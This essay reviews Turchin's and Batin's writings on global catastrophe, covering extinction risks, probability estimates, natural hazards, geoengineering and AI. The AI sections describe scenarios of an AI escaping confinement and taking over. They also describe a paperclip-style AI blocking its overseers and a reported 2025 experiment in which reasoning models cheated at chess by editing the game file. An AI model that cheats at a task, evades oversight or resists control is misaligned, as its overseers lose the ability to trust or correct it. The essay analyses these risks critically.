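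Turchin hoped the chart would help him predict new risks, but the comparison with chemistry is overstated here. Dmitri Mendeleev could describe undiscovered elements because chemical properties recur in a regular pattern, so he could infer what belonged in a gap in his table from its neighbours. No known law links the mechanisms of extinction in this way. An empty cell in Turchin's chart can usefully prompt someone to ask whether a danger is missing, but the cell may be empty because no such danger exists.

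One reader objected that the chart mixed extinction with the collapse of civilisation and included things that were merely bad, such as fascism. Turchin answered that he meant to show only extinction risks, but that a collapse or a dangerous ideology raises the probability of extinction. He proposed moving such items to a separate line of "second level risks". This would let the chart include causes of extinction while keeping his narrow sense of "global catastrophe".

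Turchin also sorted the risks from artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky's chapter, which Turchin had translated, concentrates on a self-improving AI whose makers gave it the wrong goal. In later work Turchin identified several dozen ways AI could cause a global catastrophe and arranged them by stage. An AI might cause one before it begins to improve itself, or during its rapid growth, when it uses whatever instruments it can reach to escape its makers' confinement. After taking over the world, it might cause one by pursuing goals plainly hostile to human interests or a flawed version of friendliness. Even an AI that had served people well might later stop working because of a technical fault, which would be fatal if they had come to depend on it. Turchin concluded that no single simple measure would make AI safe. That follows if the scenarios have different causes, since giving an AI good goals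 does not prevent a fault that halts it.

In another piece, which he revised several times before publishing it as an article in 2018, Turchin considered how an alien AI could reach us through the search for radio signals from other civilisations. A message could contain a computer program, and people might run it out of curiosity.

A complete list of ways to kill everyone could itself be dangerous, so Turchin took some precautions. He had offered prizes for improvements to an earlier chart on preventing extinction, but he offered none for the chart of risks because he did not want to encourage people to be too creative. He asked anyone with a dangerous idea to write to him privately, or to mention only that the idea existed. He published the story of the probe because the film *The China Syndrome* (1979) had already popularized the idea of a reactor melting through the Earth.

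### Scenarios that combine several causes

In *Structure*, Turchin also tried to explore how one catastrophe leads to another, an idea he calls crucial. A survey that considers each danger separately can miss most of the risk. Suppose that a world war and a severe pandemic each have a 1 per cent chance of happening in the next century, and that people would survive either one but not both. A survey that rated them separately would put the risk of extinction from each at zero. If the two are independent, the chance of extinction is one in 10,000. If the war closes hospitals and damages laboratories, making a pandemic twenty times likelier, the chance rises to one in 500.

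Turchin's later examples concern survivors. After a collapse, he argues, people would live by scavenging instead of farming or manufacturing. In such an economy, output shrinks constantly, people learn few useful skills, and local warlords benefit and fight over what is left. He compares it to the former Soviet countries, where selling a factory for scrap was sometimes more profitable than running it. The survivors would also inherit "dangerous leftovers": enormous numbers of firearms, and perhaps the germ or radioactive contamination that caused the collapse.

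Turchin's most vivid example, and his weakest, is feral dogs, which he expects to hunt the survivors if 99 per cent of people die and all the dogs live. One per cent of humanity is still tens of millions of people, far more than lived on Earth at the end of the last ice age, when people had spears and shared the land with wolves. His argument about scavenging is stronger because it gives a reason why the population might keep falling, but some survivors would already be farmers, with little reason to give up farming.

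Turchin expects the world to become very unstable if many natural resources run out at about the same time while technological change keeps accelerating. He once drew a causal map of all global risks that began with evolution and the biases it left in human thinking. The map had so many connections that it was hard to read, and he concluded that people better understand maps with fewer than ten elements.

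Yudkowsky's warning about vivid detail applies most directly to such chains of causes. Any one chain described in detail is improbable, even if the many possible chains together account for much of the danger.

### Putting numbers on extinction

Turchin's 2015 chart gave probabilities for 2030 and 2050, and a reader asked how he had arrived at them. He answered that they were "more or less arbitrary". He meant them to show that the risks were high and growing, and that the risks added up to about 50 per cent, in line with other authors. In his view, probability has a completely different meaning here from its usual one, because extinction is a unique event that by definition leaves no observers. The numbers can only express how much one would bet on one scenario against another.

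This is close to Bostrom's definition of probability, and it is less unusual than Turchin suggests. Before any reactor of a new type has failed, engineers estimate the chance that one will. Extinction is peculiar because nobody could find out that a forecast of survival had been wrong.

The total is harder to defend, because Turchin did not quite report what his two sources said. He cited Leslie for a 30 per cent chance of extinction in 200 years, but Leslie's estimate covered the next five centuries. If the danger is the same every year, Leslie's figure means about 7 per cent a century and Turchin's version about 16 per cent. He also cited the British astronomer Martin Rees for 50 per cent in 100 years. In *Our Final Century* (2003), Rees gave our present civilisation no better than even odds of lasting until 2100, but civilisation could end without humanity dying out. These figures come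 from the chart, so they don't show how carefully Turchin handled numbers in the 2008 books.

He later approached the question with a mathematical model in which technology grows exponentially and so does the number of people able to cause a catastrophe. A simple version shows why the starting figures matter less than one might expect. Suppose the yearly risk begins at *r* and doubles every *T* years. The probability of a catastrophe within *t* years is then

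P(*t*) = 1 − exp[−(*rT* / ln 2) × (2^(*t*/*T*) − 1)]

If the risk of extinction starts at 0.1 per cent a year and doubles every two years, the cumulative probability reaches 10 per cent after about ten years, 50 per cent after sixteen and 90 per cent after nineteen. Most of the risk falls within a single decade. Starting with a risk ten times smaller delays the 50 per cent mark by less than seven years.

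Turchin called this period the "dangerous decade" and thought it could begin as early as the 2020s. The result depends on the assumption that the risk keeps doubling, but defences such as faster vaccines could slow the doubling. In his model, a smaller catastrophe may also stop technological growth before a larger one becomes possible. This protection fails if the number of dangerous people grows so fast that many smaller catastrophes happen at once, which together could equal a global one.

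## Futurology (2012) and its chapter on global risks

*Futurology. XXI Century. Immortality or Global Catastrophe* (Batin and Turchin, 2012) combines Turchin's subject, global catastrophe, with the end of ageing in one larger argument. Binom, a Moscow publisher of science textbooks, issued the book as a 263-page hardback almost as large as A4. Some catalogues date copies to 2013, but the publisher's page gives 2012. Russian publishers often print the coming year in books that appear late in the autumn, which may explain the difference.

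The text was also online by about the end of 2012. *Future of Humankind* (Ursul and Ursul, 2012), in a journal issue dated that December, cites the book by a web link instead of its Binom edition. The paper was evidently finished shortly after 21 December, since it mentions that this supposed Mayan date for the end of the world had passed safely.

Binom published another large hardback on the subject in the same year, *Racing with Death* (Rodionov, 2012). According to the publisher's description, it covers epidemics, geological disasters and asteroids, and looks for ways to prevent a general collapse. In *Futurology*, Batin and Turchin give much more space to dangers that people might create. They estimate the chances of different futures from historical patterns, social trends and technical progress, then propose practical steps for readers. The ninth chapter surveys the global risks, and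 a separate chapter covers artificial intelligence.

### Immortality or catastrophe

The book's thesis is that rapid technical progress leads either to physical immortality or to a global catastrophe, and that the choice may come in this century. "Physical immortality" means that people no longer die of old age, though they could still die in accidents. If everyone kept a yearly risk of death of one in 2,000, roughly that of a healthy young adult in a rich country, people would live about 2,000 years on average.

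The dilemma leaves out the most ordinary future, in which people in 2100 still grow old and die while humanity carries on. Suppose that each decade brings a 5 per cent chance of a global catastrophe and a 5 per cent chance that medicine defeats ageing. The chance that neither happens in ten decades is then 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. It would fall below 5 per cent only if the combined chance of the two outcomes reached about 26 per cent per decade. The claim that one or the other must happen by 2100 is therefore a strong one about the speed of technology. The publisher writes more cautiously that the choice "might happen in this century".

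The dilemma is easier to defend over several centuries. A technology that can repair every cell in a human body can probably also destroy every human body, so a civilisation that keeps advancing will eventually have both powers and must use them safely or die. This argument assumes that progress continues, but it could stop. In the last week of 2012 the Moscow weekly *Itogi* published an article on the same theme, *Humanity is at a crossroads* (Kryuchkov, 2012). It reports the view of Alexander Chikunov, who had spent two years studying long-range forecasts, that the next 50 to 60 years will bring either extraordinary flourishing or gradual decline. He feared that existing technology could not supply nine or ten billion people with water, food and energy. Such a poorer world would have neither immortality nor a global catastrophe in Batin and Turchin's sense.

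Both outcomes could also happen. People might end ageing in 2070 and die in a war in 2090. Ursul and Ursul retell a much grander version from the Soviet philosopher Evald Ilyenkov's essay *Cosmology of the Spirit*, in which very highly developed thinking beings deliberately set off a cosmic catastrophe to restart a dying universe, and die in the process.

Some critics deny that the good outcome would save humanity. Nikiforov (2021), a philosopher at the Russian Academy of Sciences, argues that the transhumanists' scenarios end in humanity's demise, as do those of the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the Club of Rome. Kryuchkov raises a similar worry about merging people with computers. Whether humanity would survive in these scenarios depends on what counts as human. Most people would still consider a 300-year-old woman with replaced organs human, and her existence would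 not count as an extinction. A society of edited copies of human minds is a harder case, and Batin and Turchin's words "immortality" and "catastrophe" could both describe it.

The title also compares a catastrophe, which happens to the species, with physical immortality, which belongs to individuals. The direct alternative to extinction is the survival of the species, which mortal people can ensure by having children, as they always have. Ursul and Ursul ask whether "death or immortality" awaits the human race, and they mean the immortality of society. They take the idea from the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who wrote in 1911 that humanity's progress would be endless because people would leave the Earth. They add a further possibility, that society might develop into a higher, "post-social" stage of matter. This would be a change of kind, so it fits neither half of Batin and Turchin's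 title.

The thesis that the only possible futures are life extension and global catastrophe works better as an appeal than as a forecast. According to the publisher, the book is meant to move readers to act for the first and against the second. Those goals support each other, because nobody can live for 2,000 years in a world that ends after 100, and a reader can accept that without accepting the forecast.

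### Engineered diseases and self-copying machines

Biotechnology is both a benefit and a danger in the book's dilemma. Doctors who hope to stop ageing need to rewrite genes and control cells, but someone could use the same skills to make a disease worse. Nuclear weapons are different because they require a rare material that governments can restrict without stopping medical care.

It is much harder for a disease to kill everyone than to kill a great many people. The myxoma virus, which Australia released against its rabbits in 1950, at first killed nearly every animal that caught it. Milder strains became common within a few years, because rabbits that lived longer had more time to pass the virus on, and the surviving rabbits grew more resistant. Distance also protects people. Covid-19 reached most countries within three months, but several Pacific island states kept it out until 2022.

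Neither protection is certain to work against a deliberate attack. An attacker could release a disease in many places or release several diseases, and people could carry a slow infection to the islands before anyone noticed it. The natural record is therefore somewhat reassuring about accidents, but less so about deliberate attacks. The record also implies that extinction by disease probably requires either repeated attacks or a second disaster that kills the survivors, as in the combined scenarios of Turchin's earlier work.

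The American engineer Eric Drexler made the idea of grey goo famous in 1986. Machines that copy themselves from common materials would double in number with each generation, as bacteria do. Predators and limited diets hold bacteria back, and the fear is that the machines would face neither limit and would consume the biosphere.

Drexler later played down the danger. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that nanotechnological factories would not need machines able to live and copy themselves in the wild, so nobody would make them by accident. Physics also limits machines that rebuild the matter around them. They need energy and give off heat, so the faster they spread, the easier they are to detect. These arguments are good evidence against an accident, but weaker evidence against someone building such a machine on purpose.

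Nobody has built the kind of machine Drexler described. The closest real counterpart now comes from biology. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. Immune systems might fail to recognise such organisms, and few natural predators could digest them. Like the grey goo argument, the warning concerns something that copies itself and that the biosphere cannot stop. This suggests that Batin and Turchin's division between biological and nanotechnological risks may be less clear in practice.

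### Nuclear war and the doomsday device

Moiseev thought that a large nuclear war would make the biosphere uninhabitable for people. Batin and Turchin think instead that most people would survive one, so by their definition an ordinary nuclear war is not a global catastrophe.

Batin and Turchin were probably too optimistic in judging that most people would live through a nuclear war. Lili Xia and colleagues combined models of climate, crops and trade in 2022 and estimated that a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through hunger. The result depends on how much soot the burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere, and researchers disagree about that. Even if the estimate is right, hundreds of millions of people would survive, and countries such as Australia and New Zealand could still grow food, which agrees with Tarko's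 much older finding that plants would suffer little in the far south. Batin and Turchin's judgement that nuclear war would not end the species is therefore much better supported than their judgement about the number of survivors.

The chapter treats the cobalt bomb as a separate danger. The physicist Leo Szilard described the idea on American radio in 1950, to warn listeners where the arms race might lead. Ordinary fallout loses most of its radioactivity within weeks, so people in shelters can wait for it to fade. A cobalt weapon would be designed to produce fallout that lasts much longer than a shelter's supplies. It would also not need to be delivered to a target, since setting it off at home would poison the enemy along with everyone else.

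For that reason it is useless for winning a war and, like the geologist's probe, makes sense only as a threat. A state would gain nothing from a secret device, but announcing one would frighten its neighbours into trying to destroy it first, and the state would have to trust its machinery never to go off by mistake. These are good reasons why governments have not openly built one, but they do not apply to a ruler who is about to lose everything and wants revenge.

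It is also doubtful that such a weapon could kill everyone. Winds and rain would spread the fallout unevenly, and the two hemispheres exchange air slowly, so some places would receive far less radiation than others. Some people there might survive.

### Volcanoes and asteroids

For natural disasters the chapter offers something it cannot offer for the others, namely rates based on the past. It gives one supervolcanic eruption per 100,000 years and one asteroid ten kilometres wide per 30 million years. These can be turned into a chance per century if the events come at random. When an event happens on average once in *T* years, the chance of at least one in *t* years is

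P = 1 − exp(−*t*/*T*)

which is very close to *t*/*T* when *t* is much smaller than *T*. With *t* = 100, the book's figures give:

| Event | Average interval | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanic eruption | 100,000 years | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| Ten-kilometre asteroid | 30 million years | 0.0003%, or 1 in 300,000 |

The eruption is 300 times more likely, so it makes up nearly all of the total. Someone who lived for 2,000 years would have about a 2 per cent chance of seeing one.

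Both intervals may need correcting. In 2018 the statistician Jonathan Rougier and colleagues reanalysed the record of large eruptions, allowing for the many that geologists have missed, and estimated one super-eruption every 17,000 years, with a wide margin of error. That raises the chance to about 0.6 per cent a century. The asteroid interval, by contrast, is too short. An impact by a ten-kilometre body would leave a layer of debris around the world, and geologists know of no such layer since the impact that killed off the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. If such impacts came every 30 million years on average, the chance of a gap that long would be about one in nine. Many astronomers use an interval closer to 100 million years.

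The average is also a poor guide to the asteroid risk this century, because astronomers have found almost all the large asteroids that come near the Earth, and none is on course to hit it in the next hundred years. Ursul and Ursul wrote in December 2012 that there was a fairly large chance of a collision with Apophis, an asteroid a few hundred metres wide, in 2035 or 2036. Within weeks NASA ruled out a collision in 2036, and radar measurements in 2021 ruled out any for at least a century. Large comets from the outer solar system remain a danger because they can arrive with little warning, but they are rarer.

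The history of volcanic eruptions is less reassuring, and people easily misread it. Ursul and Ursul say that Yellowstone, in the United States, erupted 2.1 million, 1.2 million and 640,000 years ago. They infer a period of about 600,000 years and conclude that the next eruption is approaching. But the gaps between their dates are 900,000 and 560,000 years, which is not a regular period. The average gap is 730,000 years, so even if eruptions came at that interval, the next would be some 90,000 years away. If eruptions come at random, the long quiet does not make one more likely, and the chance is about one in 7,300 per century.

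These are all chances that an event occurs. The chance of extinction is smaller, because people may survive. Ursul and Ursul say that an asteroid would have to be more than 30 kilometres wide to wipe out humanity. That threshold is uncertain, since nobody has seen how an industrial society copes with the impact of a ten-kilometre asteroid.

The main evidence that a supervolcano could nearly wipe out humanity is the eruption of Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. Batin and Turchin follow the theory that the eruption sharply reduced the human population, and Ursul and Ursul write that it fell by several orders of magnitude. The American anthropologist Stanley Ambrose developed the theory in 1998. He linked a volcanic winter to the low genetic diversity of living people, which suggests that our ancestors were once few.

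Archaeologists have since found evidence that people lived through the eruption. Michael Petraglia and colleagues reported in 2007 that similar stone tools lie above and below the Toba ash at sites in southern India. In 2018, Eugene Smith and colleagues reported microscopic glass from the eruption at two sites on the south coast of South Africa, where people had lived continuously and occupied the area more intensively afterwards. John Kappelman and colleagues reported in 2024 that people in north-western Ethiopia adapted to drier conditions around the time of the eruption by eating more fish. Sediments from Lake Malawi show no marked cooling in East Africa.

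These sites don't rule out deaths, and some regions may have suffered badly. But a fall of several orders of magnitude would have left most inhabited places empty, and archaeologists would be unlikely to keep finding the exceptions. The genetic evidence has other explanations too. Small groups that left Africa carried only part of its genetic diversity, and the "effective" population that geneticists calculate is a kind of long-run average that can be far below the number of people alive. Toba is therefore weak evidence that a supervolcano could cause extinction, and somewhat better evidence that people can survive one.

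The length of human history puts a rough upper limit on natural extinction risks of every kind. Our species is about 300,000 years old, or 3,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction had been 0.1 per cent a century, the chance of lasting this long would have been 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or 5 per cent. A much higher risk is hard to reconcile with our survival. Bostrom's objection about observers applies to this estimate, since only survivors can make it.

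The lifetimes of other species are less open to that objection. Ursul and Ursul cite the Russian scientist K. S. Losev, who says that earlier hominid species lasted no more than one or two million years. If the risk was constant, an average lifetime of that length implies a risk of 0.005 to 0.01 per cent a century, though some of those species will have evolved into another rather than died out. At 0.01 per cent, and with one super-eruption per 100,000 years, at most one eruption in ten can have been fatal to a typical hominid species. With Rougier's rate, it is at most one in about 60.

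By the book's numbers, natural disasters are a small part of the danger in any one century, well below 0.1 per cent. Only natural risks have a long record. Nobody can do the same calculation for engineered diseases, because people have been able to make them for only a few decades.

### Cutting emissions or cooling the planet

Climate change has both natural and human causes, and the chapter presents a choice between two remedies. Governments can cut carbon dioxide emissions, or spray fine particles known as aerosols into the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight back into space. Batin and Turchin forecast that governments would choose aerosols.

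The method imitates volcanoes. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, sulphate particles cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or two. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko had proposed deliberately doing the same in 1974. Paul Crutzen, whose work on smoke had led to the 1983 predictions of nuclear winter, revived the proposal in the West in 2006. Both ideas rely on airborne particles cooling the Earth. The Russian climatologist Yuri Izrael ran a small outdoor trial near the ground in 2009.

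There are strong economic reasons to expect this forecast to come true. Cutting emissions is expensive, takes decades, and benefits every country whether or not it contributes, so each government is tempted to leave the work to others. Aerosols would cost perhaps a few billion dollars a year and act within months, and a single large country could spray enough to affect the whole planet. A government facing repeated deadly heatwaves might decide to spray them without waiting for other countries to agree.

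The two remedies are not equivalent, however. The particles fall out of the air within a year or two, so someone would have to keep replacing them for the centuries that the carbon dioxide remains. If the spraying stopped, the warming it had hidden would arrive within a decade or so, much faster than ordinary climate change. Aerosols also do nothing about the acid that carbon dioxide forms in the oceans, and they could shift rainfall from some countries to others.

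In 2013 Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra described how an interruption in aerosol spraying could turn one disaster into two. If a war or pandemic destroys the society that does the spraying, the survivors must also cope with sudden heating. This is a good example of the crucial interactions that Turchin had asked researchers to study, and it is a reason not to treat aerosols simply as the cheaper choice.

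By 2026 no government had adopted the method. Mexico announced a ban in 2023, after an American company released sulphur from balloons there. Harvard University abandoned a planned outdoor experiment in 2024. Tennessee and Florida have outlawed such work, while a British government agency has funded research that includes small outdoor trials. Meanwhile, international rules have required ships to burn fuel with much less sulphur since 2020, which cleans the air but also removes particles that had been masking some of the warming.

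Emission cuts have not succeeded either. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached another record in 2025, although they have fallen for years in Europe. The forecast has therefore not come true yet, but it is more plausible than it would be if the world had cut emissions quickly.

### Consequences that nobody intended

The chapter also covers disasters that nobody plans and that are on no list of known dangers. Here it draws on two sociologists. One is Robert Merton, whose 1936 essay on the unanticipated consequences of purposeful action traced them partly to ignorance and error, and partly to the "imperious immediacy of interest", when people want a result so badly that they do not consider what else will follow. Someone who sprays aerosols to end a heatwave might do this.

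Merton also noticed that public predictions can change what they predict. Marx had forecast that workers would grow steadily poorer, and Merton suggested that the spread of this forecast helped workers to organise, which slowed the process. Similarly, if *Futurology* persuades enough readers to prevent a catastrophe, its warning will look mistaken, and a critic in 2100 will find it hard to tell whether it was a successful warning or a false alarm.

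In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee and whose processes are so closely linked that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979, a valve stuck open while an indicator suggested that it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and reduced the emergency supply that was cooling it. Each fault was small, and nobody had planned for the combination.

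Perrow's theory explains why accidents happen, but not how large they can become. A reactor accident harms a region, so applying the theory to extinction requires a system whose failure could harm everyone. The particle collider was the example that attracted most attention when Batin and Turchin were writing. The Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, first collided particles in 2009, and some people feared that it might create a small black hole or a strange form of matter that would consume the Earth.

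CERN, which runs the collider, had answered them in a 2008 safety review. Cosmic rays strike the Earth with more energy than the collider can produce, and over billions of years they have caused as many collisions here as about a million of its experimental programmes would. Critics replied that whatever cosmic rays create flies off at great speed, while the collider could create something slow enough to stay. Physicists then pointed to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop fast particles and still exist.

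Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg raised a more general difficulty in 2010. A safety argument can contain a mistake, so the real risk is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound argument) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed argument) × P(flawed)

Suppose physicists calculate that the risk of a disaster is one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that their argument is flawed, and one chance in 10,000 of disaster if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated risk. The calculated figure is then almost no guide to the danger, which depends on how reliable such arguments are.

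This reasoning does not show that the collider was dangerous. Any argument could be mistaken, and the estimated risk depends on the chance of disaster if the argument fails. For a disaster with no known mechanism, that chance may be far below one in 10,000. The collider has now run for years without harm, which adds a little evidence that it is safe.

### Defences and their side risks

Batin and Turchin list their lines of defence in a table, with a side risk for each. This follows from the argument about unintended consequences, because a defence is itself a new technology or institution that can fail. Including the side risks makes the chapter more useful than a list of remedies.

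Examples from outside the book show how serious side risks can be. In 1977 an influenza strain that had disappeared about twenty years earlier spread around the world again. Its genes had barely changed, and many virologists think it escaped from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. If so, researchers trying to protect people from influenza caused a pandemic. During the Cold War, critics of fallout shelters argued that a government with good shelters might be more willing to risk a war, or that its enemy might suspect it of preparing one. Worldwide surveillance could catch someone making a weapon, but it could also keep a dictator in power permanently.

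Ursul and Ursul consider nuclear missiles the only way to destroy an approaching asteroid, and also mention engines that would push it aside. In 2022 NASA showed that a collision can also change an asteroid's path, when its DART spacecraft struck a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro had warned in 1994 that anyone able to turn an asteroid away from the Earth could also turn one towards it. On the book's figures, the chance of a ten-kilometre impact is one in 300,000 per century. A permanent system able to move objects of that size would therefore increase the danger from them if its chance of being misused in a century were greater than about one in 300,000. Telescopes carry no such risk, so it makes sense to search the sky first and build the engines only if a dangerous asteroid turns up.

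Side risks also limit how many defences are worth having. Suppose a threat has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and each line of defence independently stops nine such threats in ten but adds a risk of 0.5 per cent. One line reduces the total risk to about 1.5 per cent, and two reduce it to about 1.1 per cent. A third raises it to about 1.5 per cent again, because it adds more risk than it removes. If the lines can fail together, as when a war destroys both the laboratories and the shelters, each extra line helps even less.

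## The chapter on artificial intelligence in Futurology

Batin and Turchin give artificial intelligence its own chapter in *Futurology* (pages 107 to 134), about a tenth of the book, and return to its dangers in the chapter on global risks. They define intelligence as the ability to steer the future towards a goal. A strong chess player is intelligent in this sense because, of the countless ways a game can end, she regularly brings about one in which she wins.

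In 2008 Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure the ability to steer the future toward a goal. The measure is the number of times the set of all possible outcomes must be halved to leave only the fraction that meet the goal at least as well as the actual outcome. Someone who achieves the best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes scores ten halvings, or ten bits. The measure doesn't depend on consciousness or feelings, so a machine could be dangerously intelligent without either.

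Batin and Turchin's definition has the drawback of making a goal part of what intelligence means. Bostrom uses the word for "something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general", as Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) report in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. A weather model has one of Bostrom's skills, prediction, but it has no intelligence on Batin and Turchin's definition because it has no goal. A thermostat has a little intelligence on their definition because it steers a room towards 20 degrees.

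Most of the chapter's warnings concern machines that pursue a goal single-mindedly, and the definition may lead readers to assume that every intelligent machine must do this. But Burden and colleagues point out that humans, the most generally intelligent species we know of, often act out of anger or sadness and do not obviously maximise anything.

### Whether AI is possible

Many readers in 2012 doubted that machines could ever match people, and Batin and Turchin argue at some length that they could. The best reason to agree with them is that the human brain is a physical object that produces intelligence, and no known law of physics restricts intelligence to living cells. This is a strong argument that such machines are possible, but it doesn't establish when they might be built.

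The argument from evolution is that natural selection, which has no foresight, produced human minds, so engineers who can plan should be able to do so too. But evolution had billions of years and an enormous number of organisms to work with, and by Bostrom's point about observers, its success here does not show that success was likely.

Futurologists of the time also relied on the growth of computing power. Kurzweil had estimated that ten thousand trillion calculations a second would be enough to reproduce what the brain does. The fastest supercomputer passed that speed in 2011 and showed no sign of intelligence, so computing power alone was not enough. But Burden and colleagues describe how, from 2012, better hardware let researchers scale up neural networks, which had been invented decades earlier. The argument from hardware was therefore better than it looked when *Futurology* appeared.

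Batin and Turchin also reply to the British mathematician Roger Penrose, who argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that no computer could have human understanding. His argument builds on a 1931 theorem by Kurt Gödel, who showed how to construct, for any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic, a true statement that those rules cannot prove. Penrose claimed that a human mathematician can nevertheless see that the statement is true, and so cannot be following those rules. Since this holds for every such set of rules, he concluded that human understanding is not a computation.

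The weak step is the claim that the mathematician can see that the statement is true. Gödel's statement is true only if the rules are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. She can prove that the statement is true if the rules are consistent, but a computer following the same rules can prove that too. To go further, she would have to know that the rules are consistent. She could not know this about rules describing everything her own brain does, because there would be far too many to check, and mathematicians do sometimes contradict themselves.

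Penrose also needed a physical process in the brain that no computer could imitate. With the American anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he placed it in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells, where he thought quantum states might last long enough to affect thought. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that heat would destroy such states in less than a trillionth of a second, while nerve cells take about a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and colleagues disputed the calculation, but their own figure was still well under a thousandth of a second. Even if Penrose were right about the physics, engineers might one day build a device that used the same process, so his argument would at most rule out AI on ordinary computers.

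In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Penrose could still say that the systems did so without understanding, but that is no longer much of a guide to what machines can do, which was Batin and Turchin's subject.

### A sudden take-off or a gradual merger

Batin and Turchin present two views of how AI might grow. In the first, a single project builds an AI that improves itself so quickly that it outstrips the rest of the world. In the second, people gradually merge with their machines, so nobody faces an alien superhuman mind. The first view goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who observed in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The second view is closer to that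 of Kurzweil, who expects the Singularity in 2045, the point beyond which technological change becomes too fast to foresee.

Burden and colleagues recall that Rees placed Kurzweil and the American writer Vernor Vinge, who popularised the word "singularity", at the edge of "the visionary fringe" or beyond it. Both views do depend, like Yudkowsky's comparison with a chain reaction, on how much each gain in ability speeds up the next one, and nobody had measured that. If *I* is the ability of an AI project, a simple model is

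*dI*/*dt* = *kI*^*a*

where *k* is the starting rate of growth and the exponent *a* describes the returns. Below 1, each improvement makes the next one relatively harder, and above 1 it makes the next one relatively easier. Suppose a project starts at 1 and grows by 10 per cent a year at first.

| Exponent *a* | After 10 years | After 15 years | After 19 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
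| 1 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 16 | 400 |

With an exponent of 1.5, the formula gives an infinite value after 20 years, which means something outside the model, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, must stop the growth. During the first decade the three projects would look fairly similar, so an observer could not easily tell which kind of growth was under way.

The exponent also affects whether a take-off would be local. If one project starts 10 per cent ahead of its rival, its lead stays at 10 per cent when the exponent is 1. When the exponent is 1.5, the lead grows to about 50 per cent after 15 years, and after 19 years the leader is more than 200 times as capable as its rival. This holds only if the projects cannot copy each other, and in practice they can.

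Neither view describes December 2026 very well. Three American companies lead the field and overtake one another every few weeks, and the best Chinese models that anyone can download are only some months behind. AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, which is the beginning of Good's feedback, but no project has left the others behind. More than a billion people use AI, nearly all of them through a screen, and only a small number of patients have computer implants in their brains. Batin and Turchin's sudden take-off remains possible, since the table shows that its early years could look ordinary.

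### Asimov's laws

Isaac Asimov set out his three laws of robotics in a 1942 story. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the first two laws. Batin and Turchin correctly argue that these laws would not make AI safe, and Asimov himself based plots on the reasons why.

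The laws depend on words such as "harm" that the robot must interpret. Surgeons injure patients to heal them, and a robot that counted only the injury would stop every operation. The clause about inaction is more dangerous, because a powerful robot could prevent a great deal of harm by locking people indoors and taking away their cigarettes, cars and skis. The strict order of the laws is also a problem, because it puts avoiding harm before obedience. Almost every action has some tiny chance of hurting someone, so a robot that took the order literally would hardly ever obey.

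The problem of interpretation has become less serious than it seemed in 2012. AI models now learn roughly what people mean by "harm" from the large amounts of human writing they are trained on, and since 2022 Anthropic has trained its models on written principles in ordinary language. The other two problems remain because they come from the rules themselves, and would arise even if a machine understood every word.

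### The machine that calculates pi

Batin and Turchin's main example of a harmless-looking goal is a machine told to calculate pi. The digits of pi never end, so the machine can always use more computing power. If it is intelligent enough to act on the world, it has a reason to turn everything it can reach into computers, as does the superintelligence in Bostrom's 2002 paper that is asked to solve a mathematical problem. In Bostrom's best-known example, which Burden and colleagues retell, an AI told to make paperclips similarly converts the Earth into a paperclip factory and stops its overseers from interfering.

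The example of calculating pi applies only to a machine that makes plans about the world and chooses among them by the number of digits each would yield. An ordinary program that calculates pi only does arithmetic. Alexander Yee and Shigeru Kondo used such a program to compute the ten trillion digits they announced in 2011, after running it for about a year on a home-built computer in Japan. Under Batin and Turchin's definition of intelligence, any very intelligent machine is something like the planning machine, but it does not follow from the definition that engineers will build one.

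Bostrom argues that asking for a limited number of digits would not solve the problem. His example is a machine told to make exactly a million paperclips and then shut down. The machine can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it has reason to keep counting, and to turn the planet into counting equipment. If each recount halves its remaining doubt, the doubt never reaches zero, and a machine with no other goal will keep recounting for any improvement, however small.

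The machine would stop recounting if it also had to weigh the downsides. Suppose a correct total is worth a million units to it, it loses one unit with each recount, and its doubt starts at 100 per cent and halves each time. The nineteenth recount is worth nearly two units and the twentieth slightly less than one, so it stops after nineteen. This works only if the downsides include everything people would mind losing. A machine that counted only the price of electricity would ignore the people who live beside the power station. The example is therefore most persuasive as an argument that a powerful AI needs a very broad set of values, even for a narrow task.

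Experience with recent models partly supports it. In 2025 the American group Palisade Research told several AI models to win at chess against a much stronger program and let them type commands on the computer running the game. Some of the models that reason at length before acting changed the file that recorded the position so that they were winning. Older models tried this only after the researchers told them that ordinary play would fail. The models cheated without being asked to, because they had been told to win and had a way to cheat.

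The experiment does not support the most extreme step, in which the machine consumes the world. An AI model of 2026 asked to calculate pi normally runs a short program and reports the result, because training has taught it what people usually want from such requests. The danger shown by the chess games arises in tasks where training rewards success but does not adequately punish forbidden ways of achieving it.

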